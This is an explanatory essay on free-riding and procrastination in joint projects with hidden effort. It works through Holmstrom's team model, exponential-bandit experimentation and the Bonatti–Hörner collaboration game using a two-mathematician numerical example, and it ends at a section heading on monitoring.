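# Procrastination and free-riding in joint projects with hidden effort

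## Background: joint work that may never succeed

In a joint project with hidden effort, several people or firms work toward a success they will all enjoy, but each bears the burden of its own work and nobody can see how much the others are doing. Co-authorship is the usual example. Two mathematicians in different cities want to prove a theorem but do not know whether a proof exists, so their work may never succeed. In *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, a survey of the field, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) imagine such collaborators sharing a Dropbox folder, so that when one solves the problem, the other knows at once. The folder does not record the hours each has worked, so after three weeks without news, neither can tell whether the other has tried and failed or has been busy with something else.

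An author who takes a week off saves a week's work and still gets full credit if the other finds the proof. Economists call this free-riding, which means working less because other people's work brings one the same benefit. The author may also plan to do the work later, hoping that a proof will have turned up by then, which is what procrastination means in this literature. People in these models procrastinate because they calculate that waiting is in their interest, not because they lack willpower.

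Each week of work without a proof also gives the authors some evidence that no proof exists, which makes the next week look less worthwhile. Economists long studied the sharing of rewards and learning from failed attempts in separate literatures, and it helps to consider them separately first.

### Shared output, private cost

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyzes what happens to effort when a team shares its output. Moral hazard is the problem that arises when one person's actions affect others who cannot observe them. In Holmstrom's basic model, the team's total output is visible but individual effort is not, so pay can depend only on the total. The work is known to be feasible, and each member chooses an effort level once.

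Suppose a member's first hour on a job adds $60 to the team's revenue, the second $45, the third $30 and the fourth $15, and each member values an hour of leisure at $18. The team does best if each member works three hours, because the fourth hour adds only $15. But if two members split the revenue equally, each receives only $30 from their first hour, $22.50 from their second and $15 from their third, so each stops after two hours. In a team of three, each stops after one hour. In a team of four, nobody works, although all four would be better off if everyone worked three hours.

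Holmstrom showed that no rule for dividing the whole output among the members, equal or not, gets them to work efficiently. Border's (2004) lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, fill in the proof for the general case, and the same reasoning applies to the two-person team above. A member who skips the third hour saves $18 and lowers revenue by $30. To deter this, the member's pay must drop by at least $18 whenever revenue comes in $30 short. Because nobody knows which member skipped the hour, both must lose at least $18, or $36 together. But revenue falls by only $30, so a rule that divides all of it cannot deter both members.

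Members can be motivated to work efficiently if their pay is allowed to add up to less than the output. In Border's version, each member gets a fixed sum if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. For example, an owner could promise each of the two members $100 if revenue reaches the full $270. Three hours of work cost a member $54, so each is willing to work them as long as the other does, and the owner keeps $70. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper on the economics prize that Holmstrom shared that year, gives this as one reason why firms have outside owners. It also cites later work that makes the impossibility less sweeping in practice. Legros and Matsushima (1991) and Legros and Matthews (1993) found that a team can often get close to efficient effort while still sharing all its output, if small departures from the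 ideal plan make a shirker easier to identify.

None of this helps the two mathematicians much. They have no owner, and nobody can confiscate a theorem. More importantly, a shortfall in the consulting job means that somebody must have shirked, but the mathematicians may fail to find a proof only because the theorem is false.

### Learning from one another's trials

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) began the other literature. It builds on a standard problem in statistics, the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A player divides time between a safe machine with a known payout and a risky machine whose average payout might be better or worse. Trying the risky machine can cost money now, but the player learns something useful for later.

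Bolton and Harris gave several players copies of the same risky machine and let them watch one another. Nobody gets a share of anyone else's winnings, so the free-riding that Holmstrom described cannot arise, but players can still free-ride on information. If a neighbour's trial teaches a player as much as the player's own trial would, the player is tempted to let the neighbour take the risk. Information is therefore a public good, and the players produce too little of it.

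There is also an opposing incentive, which Bolton and Harris called the encouragement effect. A player may experiment more today because good results will lead the others to experiment too, and their trials will produce more information.

In the Bolton–Harris model, payoffs fluctuate continuously, so good and bad news arrives all the time, and the equilibrium has no closed-form solution. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) made the problem much easier by using a risky option that either pays out at random moments or never pays at all. In one of its examples, a group of oil companies can explore a virgin site, which may be rich or barren. The first discovery by any company shows all of them that the site is rich. Economists call such an event a breakthrough, and most of what follows models it as Keller and colleagues did.

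### Success at a constant rate

In the theorem example, effort *u* is costly work per unit of time, with *u* = 1 for an author who works on the problem full time. Suppose a proof exists and an author working full time finds it at a rate λ of 0.1 per week. The chance of success over a short period, such as a day, is close to λ times the length of the period. The chance of having found nothing after *T* weeks of full-time work is e^(−λT), which is 37% after ten weeks. The average wait is 1/λ, or ten weeks.

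Two authors who both work full time succeed at a rate of 0.2 per week and wait five weeks on average. Only total effort matters, so ten weeks of work by one author are worth as much as five weeks by each of two. Because the rate is constant, an author who has worked for a year is no closer to a proof than one who started this morning. The model therefore leaves out useful partial results, which makes it better suited to a search for one missing idea than to a project completed in stages, such as building a bridge.

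### Bayes' rule when nothing happens

Let *p* be the belief, the probability an author gives to the project being feasible, and suppose it starts at one half. Imagine 100 theorems of this kind, 50 provable and 50 not. After ten person-weeks of work on each, about 32 of the provable ones have been proved, which leaves 68 theorems without a proof, 18 of them provable. An author who has seen no proof after that much work is dealing with one of these 68, so the belief should now be 18/68, or about 27%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, which here is the lack of a proof.

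| Person-weeks without a proof | Chance of such silence if a proof exists | Belief *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 61% | 38% |
| 10 | 37% | 27% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 30 | 5% | 5% |

Keller and colleagues write the same thing as a rate of change. While no breakthrough comes, the belief moves according to

dp/dt = −λ · p(1 − p) · (total effort of all members).

When the belief is one half and one author is working, it therefore falls by 2.5 percentage points a week. It falls more slowly when the author is nearly certain either way, because p(1 − p) is then small. If everyone stops working, the belief doesn't change, because a lack of success is not evidence when nobody is trying.

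The formula uses total effort, which the oil companies know because Keller and colleagues assume that each company can see how much the others drill. Each mathematician knows only their own hours, so they have to guess the other's to revise their beliefs.

### Equilibrium

Members who cannot see each other's effort can use game theory to work out what the others are doing. A member's best reply is the plan that serves that member best, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each member, in which every plan is a best reply to the rest, so nobody can gain by changing plans alone. In a symmetric equilibrium, everyone follows the same plan.

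For example, two oil companies with neighbouring plots might each be deciding whether to drill a test well. A well costs 3, and its results are worth 5 to each company, whichever of them drills. Each company does best to wait if its neighbour drills, since it saves the 3 and still sees the results, and to drill if its neighbour waits, since it then comes out 2 ahead. There are therefore two asymmetric equilibria, in which one company drills and the other waits, and a symmetric one, in which each drills with a probability of 40%. In the symmetric equilibrium, waiting brings 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average, the same as drilling, so neither company has a reason to change. The probability that no one drills is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, even though a well would bring the pair 10 at a cost of 3.

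The full game unfolds over time and lets players put part of their resources into the risky option, but its symmetric equilibrium is similar. Keller and colleagues show that players experiment fully while they are optimistic, partially once they are less so, and not at all below a certain belief. That belief is the lone-worker threshold, at which a single player with no neighbours would give up, and it does not depend on the number of players.

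Their formulas show how much exploration is lost this way. Suppose a rich site is worth twice the old one, a company exploring a rich site makes a discovery every two years on average, and companies discount the future at 5% a year. Starting from a belief of one half, a company on its own would explore for 4.8 years before giving up, by which point the belief has fallen to about 8%. Two companies that maximised their joint payoff would put in 6.1 company-years between them, and five would put in 7.9. In the symmetric equilibrium, the total is 4.8 company-years whether there are two companies, five or fifty. The companies also take longer to complete the last part of that exploration, because they explore at a rate that falls towards zero as the belief nears the threshold.

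The shortfall has the same cause as in Holmstrom's team. Two coordinated companies would stop exploring at the belief where the benefit to the pair of a little more exploration just equals its cost. The company that pays for that exploration gets only half the benefit, so a company acting in its own interest stops well before that point.

The encouragement effect does not offset free-riding here. A company can get the others to explore only by making a discovery, but one discovery reveals all there is to know about the site, so the company learns nothing from the exploration that follows.

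Keller and colleagues also found asymmetric equilibria in which the companies take turns exploring. These give a higher total payoff than the symmetric equilibrium over the range of beliefs where, in the symmetric one, every company puts only part of its effort into exploring. If the companies swap roles often enough, they can get close to the coordinated amount of exploration, though they still explore too slowly. Taking turns works because the companies can see each other's work, a check that co-authors lack when they cannot see each other's hours. If a company skips its turn, the shared belief does not fall far enough for the next company to begin, and the company that skipped is worse off.

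### Bringing the two together

*Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) combines Holmstrom's shared reward and hidden effort with the learning studied by Keller and colleagues. In the model, a breakthrough by any member rewards every member and ends the project, but each member bears the cost of their own effort and cannot see how hard the others work. Because the project may be infeasible, it looks less promising the longer they work without a breakthrough, and members must decide at every moment how much effort to put in.

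*Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2017) studies hidden effort when only failures are public. Firms decide when to adopt a technology that may be dangerous, such as a new medical device or hydraulic fracturing, and they all observe any breakdown, which proves that the technology is dangerous. The firms share no reward in this version, so they affect one another only through what they learn. As long as no breakdown occurs, they grow more confident that the technology is safe.

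## Writing the project down and finding the benchmarks

In Bonatti and Hörner's model, a project has *n* members, who all start with the same belief *p*₀ that it is feasible. At every moment each member chooses an effort *u* between 0 and 1, where 1 is full-time work. Effort is hidden and costs the member who makes it α per unit. If the project is feasible, a breakthrough arrives at a rate equal to the members' total effort; otherwise it never arrives. A breakthrough is worth 1 to every member and ends the project. Members discount the future at a rate *r*.

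Setting the prize to 1 and the success rate equal to effort is only a choice of units. Suppose two mathematicians each value a proof at $100,000, and a year away from other work costs each of them $20,000. The theorem is harder than the one in the earlier example, so if a proof exists, an author working full time needs a year on average to find it. α is the average cost of the work needed to complete a feasible project, as a share of what success is worth to one member, so here it is 0.2. If the proof took two years on average, α would be 0.4.

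The running example uses these two authors, with *p*₀ = 0.6, α = 0.2, *r* = 0.1 a year, and an effort limit of 1.

### What the assumptions leave out

Because every member gets the full prize, nobody minds who makes the breakthrough. Wu (2023), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, studies a more general game in which the member who succeeds can receive more or less than the others. In a patent race, for example, a rival's success can leave a firm worse off than before. Wu finds that such firms work too long on failing projects because each fears that another will succeed first. When a rival's success leaves them better off, as it does for the two mathematicians, they give up too early. Hörner and Skrzypacz had written in 2016 that they knew of no model in which strategic interaction led to too much experimentation. The theory's results therefore depend on the shared prize and do not carry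 over to rivals who lose when somebody else wins.

A race in which only the first to succeed is paid eliminates free-riding in one special case. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models investors who arrive one after another, each with a single chance to invest. When results come immediately, they invest the same amount, at the same speed, as a funding agency that collected the prize itself.

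They are mainly interested in results that arrive late, which the joint project also excludes. A new drug takes a median of 7.3 years to get from its first human trial to marketing authorisation, and in the meantime nobody knows whether an earlier attempt has already succeeded. Investment then stops and starts. In one of their examples, with a lag of one period and an initial belief of 0.4, investors pause for slightly more than half of every period to see whether someone else has already succeeded. The mathematicians never wait like this, because a proof appears in the shared folder as soon as one of them finds it.

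Neither of them can hide a proof, either. In *Delay and Deadlines*, Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014) let partners keep a success to themselves. For example, if two entrepreneurs are both looking for money for the same venture, the one who finds an investor may say nothing so that the other keeps looking. This is tempting only because a second investor would add something to the venture. In Bonatti and Hörner's model, there is only one breakthrough to find, so neither partner has this reason to hide it.

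The model leaves out partial progress and also assumes that all the members work on a single project, so one member's failed attempt is bad news for all of them. *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) compares this with a team whose members work on separate projects. On a vaccine team, a failed attempt counts against everyone's work if all the members rely on the same technology, but the others learn nothing about their own chances from it if they are trying different technologies.

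Two simplifications mainly affect the shape of the results. The first is that cost rises in proportion to effort, so the twelfth hour of the day costs no more than the first. In Brütt's laboratory version, an effort *e* costs 2*e*² and the prize is 13 for each member. With costs that rise faster than effort, people would tend to ease off as they lost hope instead of stopping all at once. The second simplification is that the members are equally productive. Wu points out that if they were not, the best joint plan would have some of them stop earlier than others.

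### How the belief falls

The belief equation for the oil companies carries over to this project, with λ set to 1. It takes one application of Bayes' rule, which Keller and colleagues work through for any number of players. Write *U* for the total effort of all members and consider a very short time *dt*. If the project is feasible, the members get through that time without a breakthrough with probability 1 − *U dt*. If it is infeasible, they are certain to. After a short time without success, the belief is therefore

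p + dp = p(1 − U dt) / (1 − pU dt).

Subtracting *p* from both sides leaves −p(1 − p)U dt on top of a fraction whose bottom is almost exactly 1, so

dp/dt = −p(1 − p) · U.

The equation is easier to use in terms of odds, the probability that the project is feasible divided by the probability that it is not. Dividing both sides by p(1 − p) shows that the logarithm of the odds falls at the rate *U*. After *s* units of total effort without a breakthrough, the odds are therefore the initial odds times e^(−s). The mathematicians start with odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A person-year of effort without a breakthrough multiplies these by 0.37, lowering them to 0.55, which corresponds to a belief of 0.36.

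The table below shows how the belief changes as unsuccessful work accumulates. The last two columns give the net gain per unit of effort from a little more work, for the person who does it and for the two authors together.

| Person-years without a proof | Belief *p* | Gain to the worker, *p* − 0.2 | Gain to the pair, 2*p* − 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
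| 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 1.79 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2.0 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 2.5 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| 2.60 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | −0.13 | −0.06 |

### A lone worker stops at p = α

For an author working alone, a little more work brings the prize at the rate *p* and costs α, so it is worth doing as long as *p* is above α. Once the belief *p* falls to α, the author should stop for good, because further failures can only lower it.

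Until then, the author should work as fast as the effort limit allows. Suppose the author instead puts off a month of worthwhile work. Nobody else is working, so no evidence arrives during the delay, and the work is exactly as promising afterwards as before. The only change is that its net gain comes later, and discounting makes a later gain worth less. The calculation that Klein and colleagues give for their funding agency, in the case without a lag, leads to the same rule.

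In the example, the odds have to fall by a factor of 6, from 1.5 to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The lone author therefore works for ln 6 = 1.79 years. If a proof exists, the chance of not having found it by then is 1/6, so the author succeeds with probability 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.50. There is also a 10% chance that the author abandons a theorem that has a proof.

To find the payoff, start with the chance that the author is still working after *t* years, which is 0.4 + 0.6e^(−t). The 0.4 is the chance that no proof exists, and the other term is the chance that one exists but the author has not found it. Only in that latter case can work succeed, so the expected net gain per year at time *t* is

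0.6e^(−t) − 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.6e^(−t)) = 0.48e^(−t) − 0.08.

This reaches zero when e^(−t) is 1/6, which confirms the stopping time. Discounting at 10% a year and adding up over the 1.79 years gives

∫ e^(−0.1t) (0.48e^(−t) − 0.08) dt = 0.3756 − 0.1312 ≈ 0.244.

We can check this with a rougher calculation without discounting. The author expects to work for 0.4 × 1.79 + 0.50 = 1.22 years, at a cost of 0.243. With a 0.50 chance of winning a prize of 1, the expected payoff is 0.50 − 0.243 = 0.257. The discounted value is slightly lower, as it should be.

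The discount rate affects this payoff but not the stopping belief, which is α however patient the author is. For the oil companies, the stopping belief does depend on the discount rate. In their example a rich site is worth twice the old one, so at a belief below 50% exploring costs a company more than it brings in right away. A company on its own still explores until its belief falls to about 8%, because a discovery also opens up years of better drilling, and the present value of those future profits depends on the discount rate. At 10% a year instead of 5%, the company would stop at about 14%. In Wu's general formula, which covers both cases, the stopping belief is the cost of effort divided by the product of the success rate and the value of everything a breakthrough brings, including later income. A proof is worth a fixed amount on the day it appears, so the formula reduces to α.

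### A coordinated team stops at p = α/n

If the members agree to maximise their joint payoff, a unit of effort still costs α, but a breakthrough counts *n* times, once for each member. More work is worth doing as long as *np* is above α, so the team stops at *p* = α/*n*. Wu's formula gives the same threshold if the total prize is *n* and a breakthrough does not change anyone's later income.

The argument against delay also holds for the team. Whatever total amount of work is worth doing, the members want it done as early as possible, so everyone works full time until the threshold and then stops. Whether the members can see each other's effort doesn't matter for this benchmark, since by assumption they all follow the agreed plan.

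For two authors the threshold is 0.1, or odds of 1/9. The odds must fall from 1.5 to 1/9, a factor of 13.5, which takes ln 13.5 = 2.60 person-years, or 1.30 years with both at work. They succeed with probability 0.6 × (1 − 1/13.5) = 0.556. Each author wins the prize at twice the lone author's rate while paying for only one person's work, so the expected net gain to each, per year, is

2 × 0.6e^(−2t) − 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.6e^(−2t)) = 1.08e^(−2t) − 0.08.

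Discounted and added up over 1.30 years, this comes to 0.4808 − 0.0976, or about 0.383 for each author. The undiscounted check works here too. The pair expects to put in 0.4 × 2.60 + 0.556 = 1.60 person-years, or 0.80 each. That effort costs each author 0.160, which leaves 0.556 − 0.160 = 0.396.

| | Stops at belief | Person-years before giving up | Calendar years before giving up | Chance of success | Payoff to each member |
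|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone worker | 0.20 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0.500 | 0.244 |
| Two coordinated members | 0.10 | 2.60 | 1.30 | 0.556 | 0.383 |
| Five coordinated members | 0.04 | 3.58 | 0.72 | 0.583 | 0.495 |

A larger coordinated team does more work in total but gives up at an earlier date. Its chance of success cannot exceed 0.6, the probability that a proof exists, and even the lone author's chance comes fairly close to that.

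Most of what the pair gains over a lone author comes from splitting the work. If two authors worked full time but stopped at the lone-worker threshold of 0.2, they would finish in 0.90 years and get 0.367 each. Continuing to 0.1 would add only 0.016 to that. In this example, a team that stops too early therefore loses little if its members have worked at full speed until then. A team could lose much more by working slowly, and how slowly its members work when effort is hidden depends on the equilibrium.

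The conflict between the authors is nevertheless plainest in the extra work between the two thresholds, which amounts to 0.81 person-years and raises the chance of success by about 5.6 percentage points. Throughout this work, an author's private benefit from working is less than the disutility of effort, 0.2 a year, even if the other author has stopped, leaving nobody to free-ride on. Both would gain from an agreement to do the work, but each would want to break it once the belief fell below 0.2.

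## Working out how hard each member works when effort is hidden

Suppose the two authors agree to work full time until the belief falls to the lone-worker threshold of 0.2, which would bring them 0.367 each. The agreement fails on the first day, even though it requires no work that a lone author would refuse, because an author who expects the other to keep it does better by waiting.

### Working now or a little later

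At the start, when the belief is 0.6, one week of full-time work costs the author about $385 and has a 1.15% chance of producing a proof, which is worth $100,000 to them. The week's expected net value is about $769.

If the author puts this week of work off for a month, the gain comes a month later, which costs the author about $6 at a discount rate of 10% a year. But a partner who works full time has a 5% chance of finding a proof during that month. If that happens, the author gets the prize anyway and saves $385 by never doing the postponed week. A 5% chance of saving $385 is worth about $19, which is more than the $6 lost, so the author does better by waiting.

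If the partner is not working at all, waiting costs the author $6 and saves nothing, so the author should start at once. If the partner works a third of full time, the chance of a proof during the month is 1.67%, and the expected saving from waiting is about $6. This offsets the cost, so the author is indifferent between working now and later.

Guo and Roesler (2016), in *Private Learning and Exit Decisions in Collaboration*, make this comparison for a more general model that contains Bonatti and Hörner's as a special case. A member moves a small amount of work, ε, from this moment to the next, a time *dt* later. By the end of the second moment the member has done the same total work either way, so the chance of success by then is the same, and so is the belief if there has been no success. *V* denotes the combined effort of the other members. Only two things change when the work is delayed.

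- With probability pV dt, one of the others succeeds first, and the member saves the cost αε.
- Otherwise the work's net gain, (p − α)ε, comes slightly later, at a cost of r dt · (p − α)ε.

The member's own remaining work does not affect the comparison. It might produce a proof before the postponed work is due, so that the postponed work is no longer needed, but work done now might also make some of the later work unnecessary, and these two effects cancel.

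Setting the saving equal to the cost of delay gives αpV = r(p − α), or

V = r(1/α − 1/p).

If the others together work harder than this, a member wants to wait. If they work less hard, the member wants to work at full speed, as a lone author does when *V* is zero. In a symmetric equilibrium neither can be the case, so the other *n* − 1 members must supply exactly this amount between them. Each member's effort is therefore

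u = r(1/α − 1/p)/(n − 1).

For the two authors at the start, 1/α is 5 and 1/p is 1.667, so each works at 0.1 × (5 − 1.667) = 0.333 of full time, or about 13 hours of a 40-hour week. In a team of five, each member's four teammates must together supply 0.333, so each member works at 0.083 of full time, or a little over three hours a week.

This equilibrium resembles the one in which each oil company drilled with a probability of 40%, because everyone does just enough to leave the others indifferent. But the authors work part time, at a level each can predict for the other, rather than randomising.

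The comparison covers only small changes of plan, but larger ones do not make a member better off either. As Hörner and Skrzypacz explain, a member who secretly slacks becomes more optimistic than the others and so has more reason to return to work.

### How belief and effort decline

Effort depends on the belief, and the belief falls at a speed that depends on effort. To find the path of both, put the team's total effort, *nu*, into the belief equation:

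dp/dt = −p(1 − p) · nu = −[nr/((n − 1)α)] · (1 − p)(p − α).

The equation becomes simple if we follow the ratio y = (p − α)/(1 − p) instead of *p* itself. A small change in *p* changes *y* by (1 − α)/(1 − p)² times as much. Multiplying this by dp/dt gives

dy/dt = −ky, where k = nr(1/α − 1)/(n − 1).

So *y* falls at a constant proportional rate, and the belief follows

(p − α)/(1 − p) = [(p₀ − α)/(1 − p₀)] × e^(−kt).

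In the example, the term in square brackets is 0.4/0.4 = 1. The rate *k* is 2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.8 a year for two authors and 5 × 0.1 × 4/4 = 0.5 a year for five. The two-author project then develops as follows.

| Years without a proof | Belief *p* | Effort *u* of each author | Hours in a 40-hour week | Chance, seen from the start, of a proof by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.333 | 13.3 | 0 |
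| 1 | 0.45 | 0.277 | 11.1 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.201 | 8.0 | 0.399 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.125 | 5.0 | 0.455 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.034 | 1.3 | 0.491 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.500 |

The exponential term shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so the belief approaches 0.2 but stays above it. At any belief above 0.2, the formula gives a positive effort. Bonatti and Hörner describe a collaboration that dwindles but continues until the project succeeds. After ten years without a proof, each author still works on the theorem for just under two minutes a week.

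Nobody would keep such a schedule, and the model produces it only because members give up nothing by staying on the project. Guo and Roesler instead assume that members have something else to do, which they can start only by leaving. In their equilibrium, both members leave after a finite time if the project has not succeeded.

Effort does not have to fall from the beginning. In Guo and Roesler's model, members can privately discover that the project has poor prospects and may stay on without working, hoping that their partner succeeds. A member who suspects that the partner has stopped working has less reason to wait for the partner to succeed, and Guo and Roesler find conditions under which effort rises for a while.

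If no proof ever turned up, the pair would eventually put in 1.79 person-years of work, the amount needed to lower their belief from 0.6 to 0.2. A lone author or a team of five would put in the same total. No team can stop for good while the belief is above 0.2, because if all the others had stopped, any member would be in the position of a lone author and would want to carry on. Below 0.2, nobody wants to work, even if all the others have stopped.

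The eventual chance of success is therefore 0.50 whatever the size of the team. To see how it builds up, convert the belief to odds, which are 0.25 + 1.25e^(−kt) at time *t*. Dividing by the initial odds of 1.5 gives the chance of having found nothing if a proof exists. The chance of success by time *t* is then

0.6 × [1 − (0.25 + 1.25e^(−kt))/1.5] = 0.5(1 − e^(−kt)).

If the authors succeed, they therefore take 1/*k* years on average, which is 1.25 years for two authors and 2.0 years for five. A lone author who succeeds takes 0.64 years on average, and a coordinated pair takes 0.40. When effort is hidden, adding a second author nearly doubles the average time to success and doesn't make eventual success more likely.

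### Too little work, and work that comes too late

The authors are still better off together than alone. Working speed doesn't affect how much work it takes to find a proof, so the pair expects to do 1.22 person-years in total, the same as a lone author, and each does only half. After discounting, each author's cost of effort is 0.104, compared with 0.225 for a lone author. The discounted value of the prize also falls, because the proof comes later, but only from 0.469 to 0.444. Each member of the pair therefore gets 0.444 − 0.104 = 0.340, while a lone author gets 0.244.

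With coordination, each author would get 0.383. The plan at the start of this section, in which they work full-time until their belief falls to 0.2, gives a payoff between that and the equilibrium payoff, and we can use it to split the loss into two parts. Under that plan, the authors do no more work than in equilibrium, but they do it as early as possible.

| | Payoff to each of two | Payoff to each of five |
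|---|---|---|
| Full-time work down to α/n (coordinated benchmark) | 0.383 | 0.495 |
| Full-time work down to 0.2 | 0.367 | 0.446 |
| Equilibrium with hidden effort | 0.340 | 0.378 |

The drop from the first row to the second is the loss from free-riding, as the authors give up too soon. The drop from the second row to the third is the loss from procrastination, as they work too slowly. Procrastination causes the larger loss whether there are two authors or five. With two, each loses 0.016 from free-riding and 0.027 from procrastination. With five, the figures are about 0.05 and 0.07.

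Economists use the word "procrastination" in different ways. Guo and Roesler use it for what this calculation measures, the postponement of work that a partner may make unnecessary. Külpmann (2025), in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, takes Bonatti and Hörner's procrastination to mean that members do less work later because past work without success makes further work look less promising.

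We can use the formula for *u* to help tell these apart. If the authors knew that a proof existed, *p* would stay at 1 however long they went without finding it. Each would still work at only 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4 of full time until one of them succeeded. They would wait 1.25 years on average, the same as authors who start out in doubt and succeed. A coordinated pair that knew a proof existed would take six months on average. So doubt explains why effort declines and why the project may end without a proof, but the authors would work slowly even if they had no doubt.

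*Experimentation in Organizations* (Moroni 2014) makes a similar distinction for workers under contract. The employer can see which worker succeeded and pays that worker a bonus. If the bonus only just covers the expected cost of effort at every moment, even a worker with no colleagues will delay. A worker who idles for a while stays more optimistic than the employer assumes, so the later bonuses, set for a more pessimistic worker, more than cover the expected cost of effort. The employer has to pay extra to prevent this, and still more in projects with several stages, to stop workers from waiting for a colleague to complete the early ones. The two authors have no employer and no rising bonus, so only a partner's possible success gives them a reason to wait.

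### What more members change

At the start, a team of five supplies less effort in total than a pair, 0.417 of one full-time worker compared with 0.667. This is because the indifference condition fixes the combined effort of each member's teammates, at 0.333 in this case. In a pair, one teammate supplies all of that amount, so the total is twice as much. In a team of five, four teammates supply it between them, and the fifth member adds only a quarter more. At any given belief, total effort in a team of n is n/(n − 1) times the amount that keeps a member indifferent, and this multiple falls towards 1 as the team grows.

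| Members | Total effort at the start | Chance of success within a year | Eventual chance of success | Average wait if successful (years) | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.379 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.244 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.275 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.417 | 0.197 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.378 |
| Very many | 0.333 | 0.165 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.400 |

Members and outsiders will disagree about the best team size. Each author prefers a larger team, because a new member shares the work without reducing anyone's prize. Someone who only wants the theorem proved soon, such as a reader waiting to use it, would prefer a single author.

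The delay also depends on the assumption that the cost of effort rises in proportion to effort. In Külpmann's model, cost rises with the square of effort, so each extra hour of work in a week is a greater burden than the last. For a project that is sure to be feasible and in which every unit of effort has the same chance of success, Külpmann finds that each person does less in a larger team but the team as a whole does more. With proportional costs, the same project moves more slowly as the team grows, since two authors would do the work of 0.8 full-time workers in total and five would do only 0.5.

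The direction of the effect therefore depends on the form of the cost of effort, at least when the project is known to be feasible. Most people can spare a few hours a week for a side project much more easily than the whole week, so the result on delay is less secure than the finding that members work too slowly. Writing from a manager's point of view, Külpmann still recommends smaller teams for projects that look less promising the more effort has gone into them, in line with the theorem.

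### Patience and the size of the prize

Effort is proportional to the discount rate, so more patient authors work less. At a rate of 5% instead of 10%, each member of the pair would start at 0.167 of full time, and their average wait, if successful, would double to 2.5 years. Each would be as well off as before, at 0.340, because everything would happen at half the speed but they would mind waiting only half as much.

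As authors become more patient and the discount rate falls towards zero, a lone author's payoff rises from 0.244 to 0.257, and each coordinated author's rises from 0.383 to 0.396. Two authors who cannot see each other's effort gain nothing, because they also delay more, which cancels the whole benefit.

This need not hold when members work on separate projects. *Coordinating Experimentation* (Ochoa, 2017) studies two firms whose innovations are worth more together, such as faster hardware and software that needs it. Each firm has a reason to pause and see whether the other succeeds, as the authors do, but the other's success makes its own work more valuable instead of unnecessary. The firms therefore do more than they would if their products were unrelated, though still less than would be best for both together, and they do best when they are moderately patient.

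A larger prize affects the authors much more than impatience does. If each of them valued a proof at $1 million instead of $100,000, α would be 0.02, and the formula would give an effort of 4.8 at the start. Since nobody can work more than full time, both would work at the limit of 1 until the belief reached 0.025, when the formula would fall below 1. By then they would have spent 4.07 of the 4.30 person-years they would ever put in. The authors start out full time for any prize above about $233,000. So procrastination mostly affects projects that are worth doing but not overwhelmingly so, or members who give up a lot to work on them.

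Having something attractive to do afterwards can also discourage delay. In Guo and Roesler's model, members take up their outside option as soon as the project succeeds, so a better option makes them more eager to finish rather than tempting them away. Guo and Roesler find that a better option brings the members' payoff closer to what they could achieve by cooperating, and that if the option is good enough, they work full time and achieve that payoff.

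### Unequal shares

The symmetric equilibrium is not the only one, as Bonatti and Hörner note in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*. In the simplest alternative, the first author works full time until the belief falls to 0.2, and the second does nothing. The first has no reason to wait because nobody else is working. The second prefers to wait because the first's effort is well above 0.333, the level that would leave the second indifferent between working and waiting. When the first author stops at a belief of 0.2, the second does not want to take over.

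The author who does all the work gets 0.244, the same as when working alone, and the idle one gets 0.469. Their average of 0.357 is higher than the 0.340 each gets when they share the work equally. The proof is also finished sooner, after 0.64 years on average instead of 1.25. In a team of five where only one member works, the average is 0.424, compared with 0.378 in the symmetric equilibrium. Sharing the work equally is therefore wasteful here, because each member waits for the others to do it.

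Many arrangements lie in between. One author can work alone at full speed until the belief falls to any chosen level between 0.6 and 0.2, after which both work at the slow symmetric rate. While one works and the other waits, each is content with their role given what the other is doing.

Taking turns at full speed, which helped the oil companies, does not work for these two authors. Suppose the first is supposed to work for a year and the second for the next 0.79 years. Near the end of the first year, with no proof yet, the first author considers skipping the last week and doing it after the partner's turn, if it is still needed. The partner has a 19% chance of finding a proof in the meantime, which would save the first author $385, so waiting saves about $75 on average and costs only about $10 in delay. The partner cannot see the skipped week and starts on schedule, so nothing deters the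 first author from skipping it. The same reasoning applies to the weeks before it, so when effort is hidden, an author will not work hard now if the partner is going to work hard right afterward.

The model does not determine which author does the work. Each would rather be idle, and the one who works would prefer the symmetric equilibrium, so they may find it hard to agree to leave everything to one person without some payment between them. They also gain less from such an agreement if costs rise steeply with effort. Külpmann, whose model also has many asymmetric equilibria, studies only the symmetric one, partly because with quadratic costs the best joint plan always divides the work equally.

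Someone with authority over the team could give the project to one member. Moroni reports that in 2009 Bonatti and Hörner considered a version in which an employer hires the team but cannot tell who made the breakthrough. Free-riding harms that employer so much that hiring a single person is better.

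## Deciding whether members should see one another's effort

Suppose the authors' shared folder also kept a reliable log of the hours each of them works, so that neither could idle unnoticed. Bonatti and Hörner found that better monitoring does not necessarily reduce free-riding. In the simplest equilibrium with a log, both authors work less than they would without one.

### What a partner learns from the log

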